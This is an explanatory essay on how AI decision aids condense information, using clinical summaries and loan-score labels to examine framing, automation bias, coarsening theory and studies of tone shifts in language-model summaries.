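# Presenting information in AI decision aids without misleading the people who use them

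## How decision aids shorten and rearrange information, and what counts as misleading

A decision aid is software that gives information or advice to a person who still makes the decision. Hospitals use such aids to condense patient records and flag patients at risk, and employers use them to sort job applicants. Every aid turns a source (the full record, data, article or model output) into a display, which is what the user sees. The display usually shows less than the source contains. A display is misleading if it leads users to beliefs or decisions that the source does not support, even if every statement on the screen is true.

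Suppose a 71-year-old man comes to an emergency department short of breath. His record is forty pages long, but the doctor's screen shows five lines: heart failure since 2019; diabetes, treated with tablets; two admissions this year for breathlessness; weak pumping on the last heart scan; and a daily diuretic (a drug that clears excess fluid). Beside them is the word "high", because a statistical model puts his chance of needing intensive care within a day at 0.62 and the software labels anything above 0.6 as "high". The screen leaves out the blood clot he had in his lung in 2021, which is described on page 12 of the record, and a note on page 31 from his family doctor, who stopped his blood thinner nine days ago.

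Four operations can produce a display like this one. Selecting keeps some items and drops others, as when the display keeps the diabetes but omits the clot. Summarising in words replaces passages with new, shorter sentences, so that several pages of cardiology letters become "weak pumping on the last heart scan". Coarsening replaces a fine scale with a few categories, so that 0.62 and 0.97 both become "high". Rearranging without removal keeps everything but changes the order, grouping or layout. If the software had kept all forty pages and sorted them under "heart", "diabetes" and "other", a reader with enough time could still find the clot somewhere near the back, which is impossible with the five-line display.

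### Why aids show less

The most pressing reason to shorten information is lack of time. Patterson, Hekman and colleagues (2024), in *Call me Dr Ishmael*, counted the earlier notes available to doctors at 730,968 emergency visits in one American health system. The median visit had 5 notes and 1,735 words in 2006, when the electronic record was introduced, and 359 notes and 58,662 words in 2022. By then, nearly one chart in five was longer than *Moby Dick*. Part of that growth reflects a new system filling up, and the notes repeat one another a good deal. Still, an emergency doctor who takes on three new patients an hour has about 20 minutes for each, including the examination, tests and treatment. Reading the median chart at 250 words a minute would take almost four hours. The invented patient's forty pages, at 500 words a page, are about a third as long as that chart.

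The economist Herbert Simon wrote in 1971 that "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention" (excerpted in Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload*, 2015). He argued that most of the burden of information falls on the person who receives it, so a new information system relieves an organisation only if it absorbs more information than it puts out. By that standard, an aid that adds three panels to a doctor's screen makes things worse if she still needs to open the chart, however good the panels are. *Choice, Uncertainty, and Decision Superiority* (Ward, 2023) reviewed the evidence on giving decision makers more information and more options. Both tend to raise people's confidence, but they can make the decision harder and its outcome worse, especially when the task is already complex. People familiar with the material are less affected. Because confidence can rise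 even when decisions get worse, evaluators who ask users whether they feel better informed may overrate these tools.

Simon's essay rests on his older idea of bounded rationality, that people choose with limited information and computing power and that a theory of choice has to include those limits. *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (Simon, 1955) contrasted this with the "economic man" of textbook theory, who can put a value on every possible outcome and work out which option is best. One of the simplifications it proposed is a form of coarsening, in which the chooser rates each outcome only as satisfactory or unsatisfactory and takes the first option found whose possible outcomes are all satisfactory. Simon tried this kind of search on two chess positions. Each had about 10²⁴ legal continuations sixteen moves ahead, and he needed to examine fewer than 100.

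Simon also addressed an objection to this approach. A house seller who regards anything over $15,000 as satisfactory treats offers of $16,000 and $25,000 alike, although any seller would prefer the larger. Simon's first answer was that offers may arrive one at a time, in which case the seller only has to accept or refuse each one. Similarly, a doctor who decides patient by patient whether to call the intensive care team loses nothing by seeing the label "high" instead of the number, provided 0.6 is the right point at which to call. But she needs the numbers if two patients marked "high", one at 0.62 and the other at 0.97, both need the last bed. A standard proof shows that an ideal user with unlimited time and flawless reasoning could never gain from seeing less, so any case for coarsening has to rest on the limits of actual users.

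Memory is one of those limits. Miller (1956), in *The Magical Number Seven*, reviewed experiments in which people heard a list and repeated it back, and put the span at about seven items. He concluded that the limit applies to chunks, meaning familiar units, almost regardless of how much information each one contains. Seven decimal digits carry about 23 bits of information, and a random English word carries about 10, so if memory held a fixed quantity of information, people would manage only two or three words. In an experiment by Hayes they managed about five, compared with about nine binary digits. A trainee telegraph operator first hears separate dots and dashes, then letters, then whole words, and can hold more of the message at each stage.

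In *The magical number 4 in short-term memory* (2001), Cowan treated Miller's seven as a rough estimate and a rhetorical device. He argued that people can hold only three to five items, about four on average, when they cannot merge them into larger chunks. Researchers still disagree about how to define and measure this capacity, according to *Modelling Working Memory Capacity* (2024).

The limit of four applies to what the doctor has to remember from page 12 to page 31. A screen doesn't need to be limited to four lines, because lines on a screen stay in view. The limit does suggest that software can help by putting related facts together, without deleting anything. A doctor can easily overlook an old clot and a recently stopped blood thinner when nineteen pages separate them. If the software shows them side by side, she can remember them as a single chunk, a man prone to clots who no longer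 takes a blood thinner.

### How presentation alone moves judgement

Framing is the best-known effect of this kind. Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked students to imagine a disease outbreak expected to kill 600 people. One group of 152 chose between a programme that would save 200 people and a programme with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72 percent chose the certain option. A second group of 155 chose between the same two programmes, described by how many people would die. Under the first, 400 people would die. The second had a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 would. Only 22 percent of this group chose the certain option. University faculty and physicians showed the same reversal.

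Tversky and Kahneman explained this with prospect theory, which holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and that each additional unit counts for less than the one before. Saving 200 lives therefore feels more than a third as good as saving 600, so saving 200 for certain looks better than a one-in-three chance of saving 600. When people count the same outcomes as losses, 400 deaths feel more than two thirds as bad as 600, so the gamble looks better. The wording "200 people will be saved" also doesn't mention the 400 who die. Summaries of records constantly involve the same choice. "Attended ten of twelve appointments" and "missed two appointments" are both true of the same patient, and a summary that uses the harsher version where the source was neutral changes the framing.

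Layout can affect decisions as much as wording can, and sometimes it improves them. In another of Tversky and Kahneman's problems, 150 people made two decisions together. They chose between a sure gain of $240 and a 25 percent chance of winning $1,000, and between a sure loss of $750 and a 75 percent chance of losing $1,000. Seventy-three percent chose the sure gain and the risky loss, and only 3 percent chose the opposite pair, which is strictly better. Tversky and Kahneman then showed a new group of 86 people each of these pairs combined into a single gamble. The first gave a 25 percent chance of winning $240 and a 75 percent chance of losing $760, and the second gave a 25 percent chance of winning $250 and a 75 percent chance of losing $750. All 86 chose the second, although the first group could have worked out the same figures from what they were shown.

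Order effects are changes in judgement caused by the order in which a person sees the same items. Every display has to put something first, and an early item may affect how the person reads the later ones, or the person may give too much weight to the latest one. In a 2024 viewpoint in a JAMA journal, Goodman, Yi and Morgan pointed out that there is no single correct answer about which data a clinical summary should include or in what order, and argued that length, organisation and tone could all influence how a clinician reads it (reported in Healthcare Innovation, 2024, *Researchers: AI-Generated Clinical Summaries Need Finetuning*). The strength of order effects in decision aids is less clear. *Should artificial intelligence be used in conjunction with Neuroimaging* describes an experiment that varied the order in which physicians saw correct and incorrect diagnostic suggestions. The order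 made no difference to whether they accepted later suggestions. But the experiment tested order across pieces of advice, so it does not show whether "heart failure" on the top line changes how a doctor reads the four lines below it.

Automation bias is the tendency to use automated cues as a substitute for one's own careful search. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, in a discussion of hiring software, quotes a definition by Mosier and colleagues in which this bias produces two kinds of error. A user makes a commission error by following wrong advice, and an omission error by missing a problem because the software did not flag it. An omission in the display, such as the missing clot, can cause an omission error. Automation bias can lead to over-reliance (following an aid when it is wrong), as opposed to under-reliance (ignoring it when it is right). *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical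 safety* separates automation bias from automation complacency, in which people become least likely to catch errors when a system has usually been reliable, they are handling several tasks and their shift is nearly over. The same article notes that automation bias is reportedly strongest when the machine reports a case as normal. A wrong "low" may therefore be harder to catch than a wrong "high".

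*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (2017) found that correct software support cut prescribing errors by 58.8 percent, and incorrect support raised them by 86.6 percent. When the software failed to raise an alert, participants missed 28.7 percent more errors than they did with no software. Whether such a tool reduces errors overall depends on how often it is right. As a rough calculation, if errors were equally common to begin with in the cases the tool gets right and the cases it gets wrong, it would have to be right about 60 percent of the time to keep the total number of errors the same.

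Experience only partly protects people from bad advice. Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside suggestions that the readers believed came from an AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, correct ratings fell from 79.7 to 19.8 percent among inexperienced readers and from 82.3 to 45.5 percent among very experienced ones, according to *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026). The experimenters made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust and then made 12 of the remaining 40 wrong, so the figures show how far bad advice can sway a reader and can't be used as an error rate for a working clinic. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026) reports that users also defer more when an output is hard to check. This matters especially for summaries, because properly checking a five-line summary of a forty-page document means reading all forty pages.

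### Three tests for a display

It helps to keep apart three things that people may mean when they call a display accurate.

The truth test compares each statement in the display with the source. A fabrication, a statement that the source does not contain, fails the test. In an example from Goodman, Yi and Morgan, a radiography report mentioned chills and a cough, and the summary added the word "fever". The addition completed a familiar pattern of illness and could have changed the diagnosis. Researchers can count how often AI summaries contain such additions by checking them statement by statement.

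The impression test compares what a reader believes after seeing the display with what a careful reader of the whole source would believe. An evaluator could ask both readers how likely it is that a clot is causing the man's breathlessness. This test is harder to run than the truth test because careful readers disagree, so the standard for comparison will often be a range of reasonable answers.

The decision test compares the decisions people make with the display against those they would make without it. Without the five-line summary, a doctor would realistically skim the chart for three minutes and might also miss the clot. A flawed summary can therefore pass the test when compared with a hurried skim but fail when compared with a thorough reading.

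The display in the emergency department passes the truth test. All five lines are correct, and even "high" is correct by the software's own definition. It fails the impression test because the five lines describe a man whose heart is failing again, while the record makes a clot a serious possibility. "High" also seems to refer to heart failure because it appears beside so many lines about the heart, even if the model based its 0.62 mostly on his oxygen level. Some readers will also take "high" to mean near certainty, but if the model is calibrated, so that its stated probabilities match what happens, 38 of every 100 such patients will not need intensive care. The display fails the decision test if the doctor doesn't open the chart because the summary looks complete, then raises the dose of diuretic and delays the scan that would find the clot until the evening.

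The tests can give different results in other cases too. If the hospital scans every breathless patient for clots, the wrong impression may do no harm. Conversely, Sivaraman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* that AI decision support can be highly accurate and still fail to improve decisions. Clinicians often report that predictive alerts flag cases that are irrelevant or that they already know about, which adds to their work. Such an alert fails the decision test, but it would be odd to call it misleading, since it gave nobody a false belief. The word fits displays that push beliefs or decisions away from what the source supports.

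No single kind of study covers all three tests. Mathematical theory can show when a coarser display could help a user who reasons imperfectly, but not how real users reason. Comparing AI summaries with their sources helps check whether the summaries are true and can reveal omissions, but it doesn't show whether any reader was misled. In controlled experiments, researchers give different people different displays of the same source, so they can trace a change in belief or choice to the display, though usually without the stakes and time pressure of real care. Studies of tools in daily use include those conditions, but they have difficulty separating the effect of the display from everything else that changed when the tool was introduced.

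## Theory: when showing less leads to better decisions

Suppose a bank's software gives each loan applicant a score, which is the estimated probability that the applicant will repay on time. Only four scores occur, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and they are equally common. They are also calibrated, so 60 of every 100 applicants who score 0.6 repay on time. The bank can show lenders either the score itself or just a label, "above 50%" or "below 50%". Lenders can work out the label from the score but not the score from the label, so it isn't obvious how showing only the label could ever be better.

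### Why an ideal user never gains from seeing less

A lender who wants only to approve applicants who will repay and refuse those who won't does best by approving at 0.6 and 0.8 and refusing at 0.2 and 0.4. She is then right in 80 percent of cases at 0.2 and 0.8 and in 60 percent at 0.4 and 0.6, or 70 percent overall.

More generally, let q be the probability that the applicant repays, and let u(a, 1) and u(a, 0) be the payoffs from action a if the applicant repays or defaults. The best expected payoff at belief q is

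V(q) = max over a of [q × u(a, 1) + (1 − q) × u(a, 0)]

For any single action, the part in brackets is a straight line in q. Approving is right with probability q, which rises from 0 to 1, and refusing is right with probability 1 − q, which falls from 1 to 0. The lender chooses the action more likely to be right, so V follows the falling line to its lowest point at q = 0.5 and then follows the rising line. A curve that follows the top edge of a set of straight lines is always convex, which means that a straight line drawn between any two points on it never passes below it.

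Pooling replaces several beliefs with their average. If 0.6 and 0.8 share a label, a lender who sees the label knows only that the chance is 0.7 on average. Because V is convex, V(0.7) can't be higher than the average of V(0.6) and V(0.8), and the same goes for any other way of merging or scrambling the scores. The statistician David Blackwell published the general result in 1953, and *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) proves it in a few lines for decisions that depend on a yes-or-no outcome. Intuitively, a user with the full scores can always ignore the difference between 0.6 and 0.8, so she can do anything a user with the labels can do.

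Pooling doesn't always make decisions worse, though. With the two labels, the lender who wants to be right is still right 70 percent of the time, because she would approve at both 0.6 and 0.8 anyway. If the bank pooled 0.4 with 0.6 under the label "about 50%", she would be right in only half of those cases, and her overall accuracy would fall to 65 percent. For an ideal user, then, pooling does harm only when it merges cases that call for different decisions.

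Which cases those are depends on the stakes. Karl, another lender at the bank, gains 1 from every repaid loan and loses 3 on every default. Approving a loan earns him q − 3(1 − q) on average, which is positive only when q is above 0.75. With full scores, he approves the applicants at 0.8 and earns 0.2 on each, or 0.05 per applicant across the whole pool. With the labels, he sees only "above 50%". He correctly concludes that these applicants have a 0.7 chance of repaying on average, expects to lose 0.2 per loan and refuses everyone. The software is then worth nothing to him because the cutoff is at 50 percent. A cutoff at 75 percent would restore the 0.05.

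### When attention is costly

Blackwell's result assumes that reading and thinking take no effort. Rational inattention, a theory that economists trace to work by Christopher Sims in 2003, drops that assumption. In this theory, people decide how closely to look at something by weighing what they would gain against the effort. The theory usually measures effort in bits, by how much the information reduces a person's uncertainty about the outcome. Learning how a fair coin landed provides one bit. In the loan example, where half the applicants repay, the four scores provide about 0.154 bits per applicant on whether that applicant will repay, and the two labels provide about 0.119.

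Gans adds this cost to Blackwell's setting. The user either ignores the tool and acts on the average, or processes its output as it comes and pays a price λ for each bit. Take two tools that are both worth using, one more informative than the other. Gans's "reversal" theorem gives the condition under which the less informative one is better:

λ × (bits saved) > payoff lost

For the lender who wants to be right, the labels lead to as many right decisions as the scores with 0.035 fewer bits to read, so they are better whenever reading takes effort. She would be right half the time without the software, and either version adds 20 percentage points. Dividing that gain by the number of bits gives the most effort per bit she will accept, measured in right decisions. The limit is 1.30 for the scores and 1.68 for the labels, so as attention becomes scarcer, she stops using the scores while she still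 uses the labels. Gans suggests that this is one reason why people leave informative probability tools unused when they are busy or have little statistical training. For Karl, the two labels aren't worth any effort to read, because they never change his decision.

The reversal depends on what Gans calls a limited menu: users must use the tool as it is or not at all, and they can't reformat its output without effort. If they could, anyone who found four scores tiring would sort them into two groups, and Blackwell's result would hold again. Gans defends the assumption on the grounds that a radiologist can't redesign the software's interface. The assumption is realistic for most products, but it limits the theorem to fixed displays, so the theorem gives no reason to withhold detail from someone who wants it.

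It also gives no reason to build a coarser model. Most of Gans's paper is about where a lender's priorities should enter the software. A bank that fears defaults could train its model to treat a missed default as three times as bad as a missed good customer. Or it could train the model to estimate plain probabilities, then approve only applicants whose probability of repaying is above 0.75. The two methods would lead to the same decisions if there were no limits on what the model could learn, but in practice developers limit a model's complexity in ways that pull its estimates towards the middle. Gans's contraction theorem states that, under certain conditions, weighted training makes this worse because it rewards fine distinctions less. If the top score shrank from 0.8 to 0.74, Karl would reject every applicant, and no change to the display could recover the difference. It follows, by Gans's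 separation theorem, that the bank should train the model for calibrated probabilities and apply its priorities afterwards. Gans notes that some common choices of weights break the conditions. Where the conditions hold, the bank should simplify the display rather than the model, because the display is easier to change later.

The theory has also been used to study how accurate machine input changes people's work, by Boyacı, Canyakmaz and de Véricourt (2020), whose paper appeared in a management journal in 2024 as *Human and Machine*. In their model, machine input always improves overall accuracy, according to theHRDIRECTOR's *Machine learning improves accuracy, but increases human workload too*. But it can also make people work harder when they are under the most pressure, from a deadline or from several tasks at once.

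In the standard formula that Boyacı and colleagues take from earlier work by Matějka and McKay, a person stops looking for information once her belief is strong enough, and how strong it must be depends on how much effort attention takes. Suppose a busy lender stops at 80 percent, in a market where 90 percent of applicants repay. She approves everyone without opening a file. Then the bank installs software that gives one applicant a score of 0.5. That applicant's file is now worth reading, and she reads until she is 80 percent sure either way. The software has made her decisions more accurate but given her more to read. So a bank can't assume that good scoring software will save time, and a drop in reading time isn't by itself a sign of a good display.

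Bits are also a rough measure of effort, because they measure how much the user learns about the outcome but not how long it takes to learn it. In this model, a forty-page patient record and a one-line summary require the same effort if a doctor learns equally much about her patient's risk from each. The theory therefore understates the case for shortening long documents. It can justify coarsening a score that is already a single number only if 0.6 is harder to use than "above 50%".

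### When users misread the score

Ines, a third lender, wants to be right, but she approves only applicants who score 0.65 or more because she combines evidence incorrectly. She reads applications sceptically and puts the typical applicant's chance of repaying at 35 percent. Her impression adds nothing to the score, because the software has already used everything in the application, but she treats it as separate evidence. A score of 0.6 means odds of 1.5 to 1 in favour of repayment. She multiplies those odds by her own, about 0.54 to 1, gets 0.81 to 1 and refuses the loan. The product reaches even odds only when the score is at least 0.65.

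She is right in 65 percent of cases, because she turns down the applicants at 0.6, most of whom would have repaid. If the bank shows her only the labels, applicants marked "above 50%" average 0.7, or odds of 2.33 to 1. Multiplying those odds by her own 0.54 gives 1.26 to 1, so she approves them. Applicants marked "below 50%" average 0.3, so she refuses them. She is again right in 70 percent of cases, although she still makes the same mistake.

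| Score | Ines, full scores: right in | Ines, two labels: right in | Karl, full scores: earns | Karl, two labels: earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 80% (refuses) | 80% (refuses) | 0 (refuses) | 0 (refuses) |
| 0.4 | 60% (refuses) | 60% (refuses) | 0 (refuses) | 0 (refuses) |
| 0.6 | 40% (refuses) | 60% (approves) | 0 (refuses) | 0 (refuses) |
| 0.8 | 80% (approves) | 80% (approves) | 0.20 (approves) | 0 (refuses) |
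| Average | 65% | 70% | 0.05 | 0 |

In *Calibrated Coarsening*, Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025) build a general method on this effect. They use the term "disagreement region" for scores at which a biased user and an ideal user would decide differently. For Ines, this region runs from 0.5 to 0.65. The method groups the region with neighbouring scores at which both users would decide alike, and shows one label for the whole group, so that the biased user responds to that label as the ideal user would. It makes few assumptions about the bias. The main ones are that a higher score never makes the user less willing to approve, and that her belief after seeing a label is some weighted average of the beliefs she would have had after seeing the scores it covers.

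Dreyfuss and Hoong prove that if the designer knows the user's own impression of the case, the best display is always a two-way label, "above" or "below" a line. This label is strictly better than the full score whenever the user's bias makes her beliefs differ from the ideal. If she would refuse without advice and puts too much weight on the software, a label drawn at the ideal line removes her error completely. If she badly underweights the software, the designer may have to reserve "above" for higher scores than would be ideal, because a weaker signal wouldn't change her decision.

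In practice, designers rarely know what the user thinks of a case. In the loan example, a lender who makes Ines's mistake follows both labels if her own impression lies between 30 and 70 percent. A more sceptical lender refuses everyone. At 25 percent, for example, she would have approved the applicants at 0.8 if she had seen the number, so the labels make her decisions worse. Moving the threshold changes which lenders follow the labels. If the upper label becomes "above 70%", only the applicants at 0.8 receive it, and lenders with impressions as low as 20 percent follow it. But "below 70%" is a weaker warning than the old lower label, so lenders at 60 percent or above override it. The recommendation for applicants at 0.6 also switches from approve to refuse.

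Dreyfuss and Hoong show that, when the designer doesn't know the user's impression, a simple rule comes close to the best two-way label. The rule is to draw the line at the "AI-only boundary", the score at which an ideal decision maker who saw nothing else would start to approve. For lenders who want to be right it is 0.5, and for someone with Karl's stakes it is 0.75. How far the rule can fall short depends on three things:

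- how much the users who follow the label differ from users in general, since the label is then good advice for the average user but not for those who act on it;
- how quickly users start or stop following it when the line moves a little;
- how many users are close to that point.

If lenders hardly distinguish a cutoff of 0.50 from one of 0.52, and few are undecided, adjusting the cutoff to persuade them gains little. Dreyfuss and Hoong expect this in most real settings. If users' impressions add no information to the score, as in the loan example, the first source of error disappears.

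The result compares one two-way label with another. It doesn't establish that the best label beats the full score when the designer doesn't know users' impressions. For that, the gains from lenders like Ines have to outweigh the losses from her more sceptical colleagues. Dreyfuss and Hoong treat this as a question for experiments, and the results of their own, with loan specialists, favoured a label at 50 percent.

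Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, offer a way to find out in advance whether showing less will help. Their method is to show people the full scores, record how often they are right at each one, and plot the results as a curve. This curve serves as V, but with the users' actual accuracy in place of the ideal user's. If it is convex, Blackwell's argument holds even for people who make mistakes, and no pooling will help. Ines's curve isn't convex. She is right in 40 percent of cases at 0.6 and 80 percent at 0.8, an average of 60 percent, but a label worth 0.7 raises her accuracy to 70 percent. In Agarwal and colleagues' fact-checking experiment, the curve was roughly convex, which favoured showing full scores.

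Agarwal and colleagues' method assumes that accuracy depends only on the probability a message conveys, regardless of how the designer arrived at it. Dreyfuss and Hoong object that this fails when the human and the software rely on the same information. Agarwal and colleagues accept the point in principle and give an extreme case in which a user's own evidence always matches the software's. If both put the chance at 0.5, she can only guess. If the software reports "either 0 or 1, equally likely", the stated probability is again 0.5, but she already knows which from her own evidence. The overlap was small in their experiment, while in the loan experiment the software had all the information the specialists had. That may explain part of the difference between the two results, and it suggests that labels are most promising where users have little to add, though in those cases the software would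 do better with no human at all.

Braghieri (2026), in *Paternalistic Information Design*, identifies when coarsening can fully correct a bias. Every category must be safe, so that the biased user takes the right action when she sees it, and lossless, so that it keeps everything in the original information that an ideal user would need. The category "above 50%" is both for Ines, but it isn't lossless for anyone with Karl's stakes, because 0.6 and 0.8 call for different actions. Braghieri also finds that biases are hardest to correct in the decisions where information is most valuable. Coarsening works well when a wide range of scores leads to the same action, but the exact score matters less in those decisions.

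Some models of biased users don't favour coarsening information. *Inform and persuade* (2026) models a well-meaning expert who advises someone who overlooks parts of the problem or updates irrationally. Better information can hurt that person, but full disclosure is still the expert's best policy. Knowing that users are biased is therefore not enough to decide whether to show them less.

### Steering and deception

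Any set of labels the bank picks will favour either Ines or Karl, because Ines needs 0.6 and 0.8 to look the same and Karl needs to tell them apart. A third label for the applicants at 0.8 would help Karl but put Ines back at 65 percent. Doval and Smolin study the general problem in *Persuasion and Welfare*, working out which combinations of gains and losses a single scoring policy can produce across a mixed population.

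Dreyfuss and Hoong claim that their method changes what users see "without deception". This is clearly right in a narrow sense, since an applicant at 0.6 is above 50 percent and the label therefore passes the truth test. It is less clear whether the label passes the impression test. Ines should conclude from it that the applicant has a 70 percent chance of repaying, which is correct for the group of applicants who share the label but ten points too high for this one. If the bank doesn't publish the average behind each label, some lenders will read "above 50%" as barely above and others as nearly certain, and the scores support neither reading. Adding a few words, such as "70 in 100 of these applicants repay", would prevent that.

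But a display can steer people without deceiving them. The label changes Ines's decision because it withholds a number that would have led her to decide differently. *Bayesian Persuasion under Bias Management* (2026) distinguishes two ways to influence someone who decides on another's behalf, and uses bank underwriting as one example. An organisation can restrict what its staff may do, or it can choose what they know. A bank that wants applicants at 0.6 to get loans could order its lenders to approve them. Lenders would see the order and could argue with it if they disagreed. If the bank pools the scores instead, it gets the same approvals, and Ines experiences each one as her own judgement.

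The steering is harder to accept because her cut-off may not be a mistake. She might approve only from 0.65 because a default hurts her about 1.86 times as much as a repaid loan helps. She would then make the same choices, but the labels would lower her average payoff from 0.107 to 0.071 a case by leading her into loans she has good reason to avoid. A designer who looks only at decisions can't tell a biased lender from a cautious one, so it helps to ask lenders for their own probability estimates as well. Dreyfuss and Hoong did this and found that most participants approved when their estimate passed 50 percent, which points to errors in belief rather than different priorities. Without such evidence, the labels are open to Manski and Sheshinski's warning in *Optimal Paternalism in a Population with Bounded Rationality* that policies based on poorly founded assumptions about behaviour may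 do more harm than good.

Even a well-founded cut-off reflects the designer's values. The AI-only boundary is 0.5 only if a wrong approval is exactly as bad as a wrong refusal, and someone has to decide whether it is. Dreyfuss and Hoong assume for most of their analysis that the bank and the lender want the same thing. *Information Nudges and Self-Control* (Mariotti, Schweizer and colleagues, 2018) studies people who give too much weight to immediate pleasure, and finds that the most helpful message for them is a simple cut-off that recommends consuming or abstaining according to the risk. It then compares this message with those that a health authority or a lobbyist would prefer. A consumer sees only a recommendation, and can't tell from its form whose interests the cut-off serves.

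The usual reply is that the bank can disclose its rule. In Dreyfuss and Hoong's model, the designer announces the rule before anyone sees a label, and their participants knew the cut-off, so the benefit, unlike that of a trick, doesn't depend on secrecy. Disclosure also lets Karl object to the rule, since a 50 percent cut-off is obviously wrong for his stakes. But it doesn't give him the applicants' scores, so he still can't tell which ones are at 0.8.

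Defenders of nudges often compare them to satellite navigation, as Sunstein does in *Paternalism and Behavioral Economics*. The device recommends a route, and the driver remains free to take another. The comparison fits a label well when the score is also on the screen. Without the score, the user gets a recommendation but has less information for judging whether to follow it.

If Ines really is double-counting, the two-label screen doesn't mislead her, because the scores support the approvals it leads her to make. It does mislead Karl, who refuses applicants he should accept given their scores, even though nobody has told him anything false. Claims that coarsening is honest therefore need to specify the decision and the user.

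### When users can open the full score

One compromise is to show the label first and put the score one click away. This seems to work well for a user whose only problem is limited attention, since she can open the score when it is worth the effort and otherwise rely on the label. Karl would ignore every "below 50%" and open every "above 50%". Half of the applicants whose scores he opens would be at 0.8 and earn him 0.2 each, so opening a score is worth up to 0.1 to him each time. Gans similarly concludes that if the developer keeps the model informative and gives it an easy interface, such as a few risk bands, users can often save attention without the model losing anything.

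Ines loses the benefit of the coarse label when she clicks to see the exact score. If she opens an "above 50%" and finds 0.6, she refuses, and her accuracy on cases with that label drops from 70 to 60 percent. She has no way of noticing the drop, and she mistakenly calculates that opening the score makes her five or six points more accurate, which gives her a reason to open it. The users who open the score will include those with unusual stakes, who should see it, and those most attached to their own impressions, who shouldn't. A bank can make the score slower to open, but that hinders Karl as much as it deters Ines.

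The order of the information may also matter. Kobayashi (2025), in *Dynamic Non-Bayesian Persuasion*, analyses senders who reveal information in stages to people who update their beliefs incorrectly. For some kinds of error, called divisible, staging makes no difference, but for others it can leave the sender better or worse off. Suppose a lender sees the label "above 50%" and raises her estimate to 70%. She then opens the score, finds 60% and treats it as new evidence. If she combines the two by multiplying the odds, her estimate rises to 78%, higher than either message justifies. A screen that replaced the label with the score, instead of showing one after the other, would make that error less likely.

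When users must pay to review a case, the label also affects which cases they review. Yang (2025), in *Algorithmic Advice, Human Review, and Shared Liability*, models a provider whose software holds a calibrated score and a user who can pay for a review, with both bearing part of the cost of errors. The provider does best by designing its advice around the beliefs at which the user would start or stop reviewing, and the advice omits fine distinctions elsewhere on the scale. It can then give the same label to cases on both sides of the threshold between approving and refusing, which is the only kind of pooling that always leaves an ideal user worse off if she acts on the label alone. Such a label can still make sense if it leads her to review the file, but a provider that shares liability also has its own reasons for wanting a human review.

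## Comparing AI summaries with their sources

A summary in words can misstate its source, whereas a label such as "above 50%" is always true of the score because it follows from the score by a fixed rule. The language models behind today's AI summaries compose new sentences, and can add facts, drop them or change the tone in the process. Researchers look for these changes by comparing summaries with their sources, by hand or with software, in studies where nobody makes a decision.

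### Changes in tone and emphasis

Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025) measured two such changes in *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*. On average across models, 26.42 percent of summaries differed in tone from their source, and 10.12 percent favoured the beginning of the source. The preprint, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025), describes the method in detail. The models summarised 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics and 1,000 interviews from the American broadcasters NPR and CNN.

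To measure tone, a separate model (GPT-4o-mini) labelled every source and every summary as positive, neutral or negative. The framing-change fraction is the share of summaries whose label differs from the source's:

φ = (1/n) × Σ I(source label ≠ summary label)

Here n is the number of summaries, and I is 1 if the two labels differ and 0 if they match.

In one review, the buyer of a Samsung tablet found it fun, light and useful for the price, and liked the apps. But it had too little storage, the extra storage card worked only half the time, the battery ran down quickly, and the buyer was returning it. The summary by GPT-3.5-turbo kept the praise for the apps, left out the price and the weight, listed the faults and ended with the return. GPT-4o-mini labelled the review neutral and the summary negative, so this item adds 1 to the sum. It is debatable whether the summary would mislead anyone,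 since the buyer was returning the tablet and presumably had a low opinion of it. The measure records that the label changed, but not which label better fits the buyer's opinion.

The labels contain errors. On 500 reviews, GPT-4o-mini's ratings agreed with the buyers' stars 92 percent of the time. If its mistakes on reviews and on summaries were unrelated, about 15 percent of pairs would contain at least one wrong label. That is about as many as three of the models appeared to change when summarizing reviews. The real figure is probably lower, because a review that is hard to classify tends to have a summary that is hard in the same way. Still, labelling errors probably account for some of the 26.42 percent.

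Most of the changes reported in the preprint were to or from neutral. In reviews, the most common change was from positive to neutral. In interviews, it was from negative to neutral, though for most models changes from neutral to negative were almost as common. Complete reversals were rare, and no model turned more than 2.2 percent of reviews from negative to positive.

To measure emphasis, Alessa and colleagues cut each source into three equal parts and checked how closely the summary resembled each part. They used an embedding, which turns a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Cosine similarity compares two lists and is 1 when they point in exactly the same direction. The primacy score is the share of summaries that are closer to the first third than to the middle third by more than 0.05:

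ψ = (1/n) × Σ I(similarity to beginning > similarity to middle + 0.05)

Suppose the summary of the tablet review had a similarity of 0.87 to the first third of the review and 0.81 to the middle third. The gap is 0.06, so the summary counts as unbalanced. If the similarity to the middle third were 0.83, the gap would be 0.04 and the summary would count as balanced. The last third doesn't affect the score, so a summary could leave out the buyer's decision to return the tablet, which comes near the end, and still count as balanced.

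In public replies to their peer reviewers, Alessa and colleagues described the 0.05 threshold as a simple heuristic. The average gaps were much smaller than that. For GPT-3.5-turbo's summaries of reviews, the average similarity was 0.848 to the beginning of the source and 0.826 to the middle. Statistical tests showed that such gaps were very unlikely to be due to chance in the five models they checked, but that doesn't mean the gaps are large enough for a reader to notice.

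Alessa and colleagues added two newer models, Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-27B, during peer review. On average, these changed the tone in 35.5 percent of summaries and favoured the beginning of the source in 18.5 percent. The preprint's averages for the four older models were 21.86 and 5.94 percent, so the two additions account for the whole increase in the published version. All six models are old by late 2026 standards, and five are small models anyone can download. The percentages are therefore a poor estimate for current products, but the newer models' results give no reason to assume that the problem lessens with each generation.

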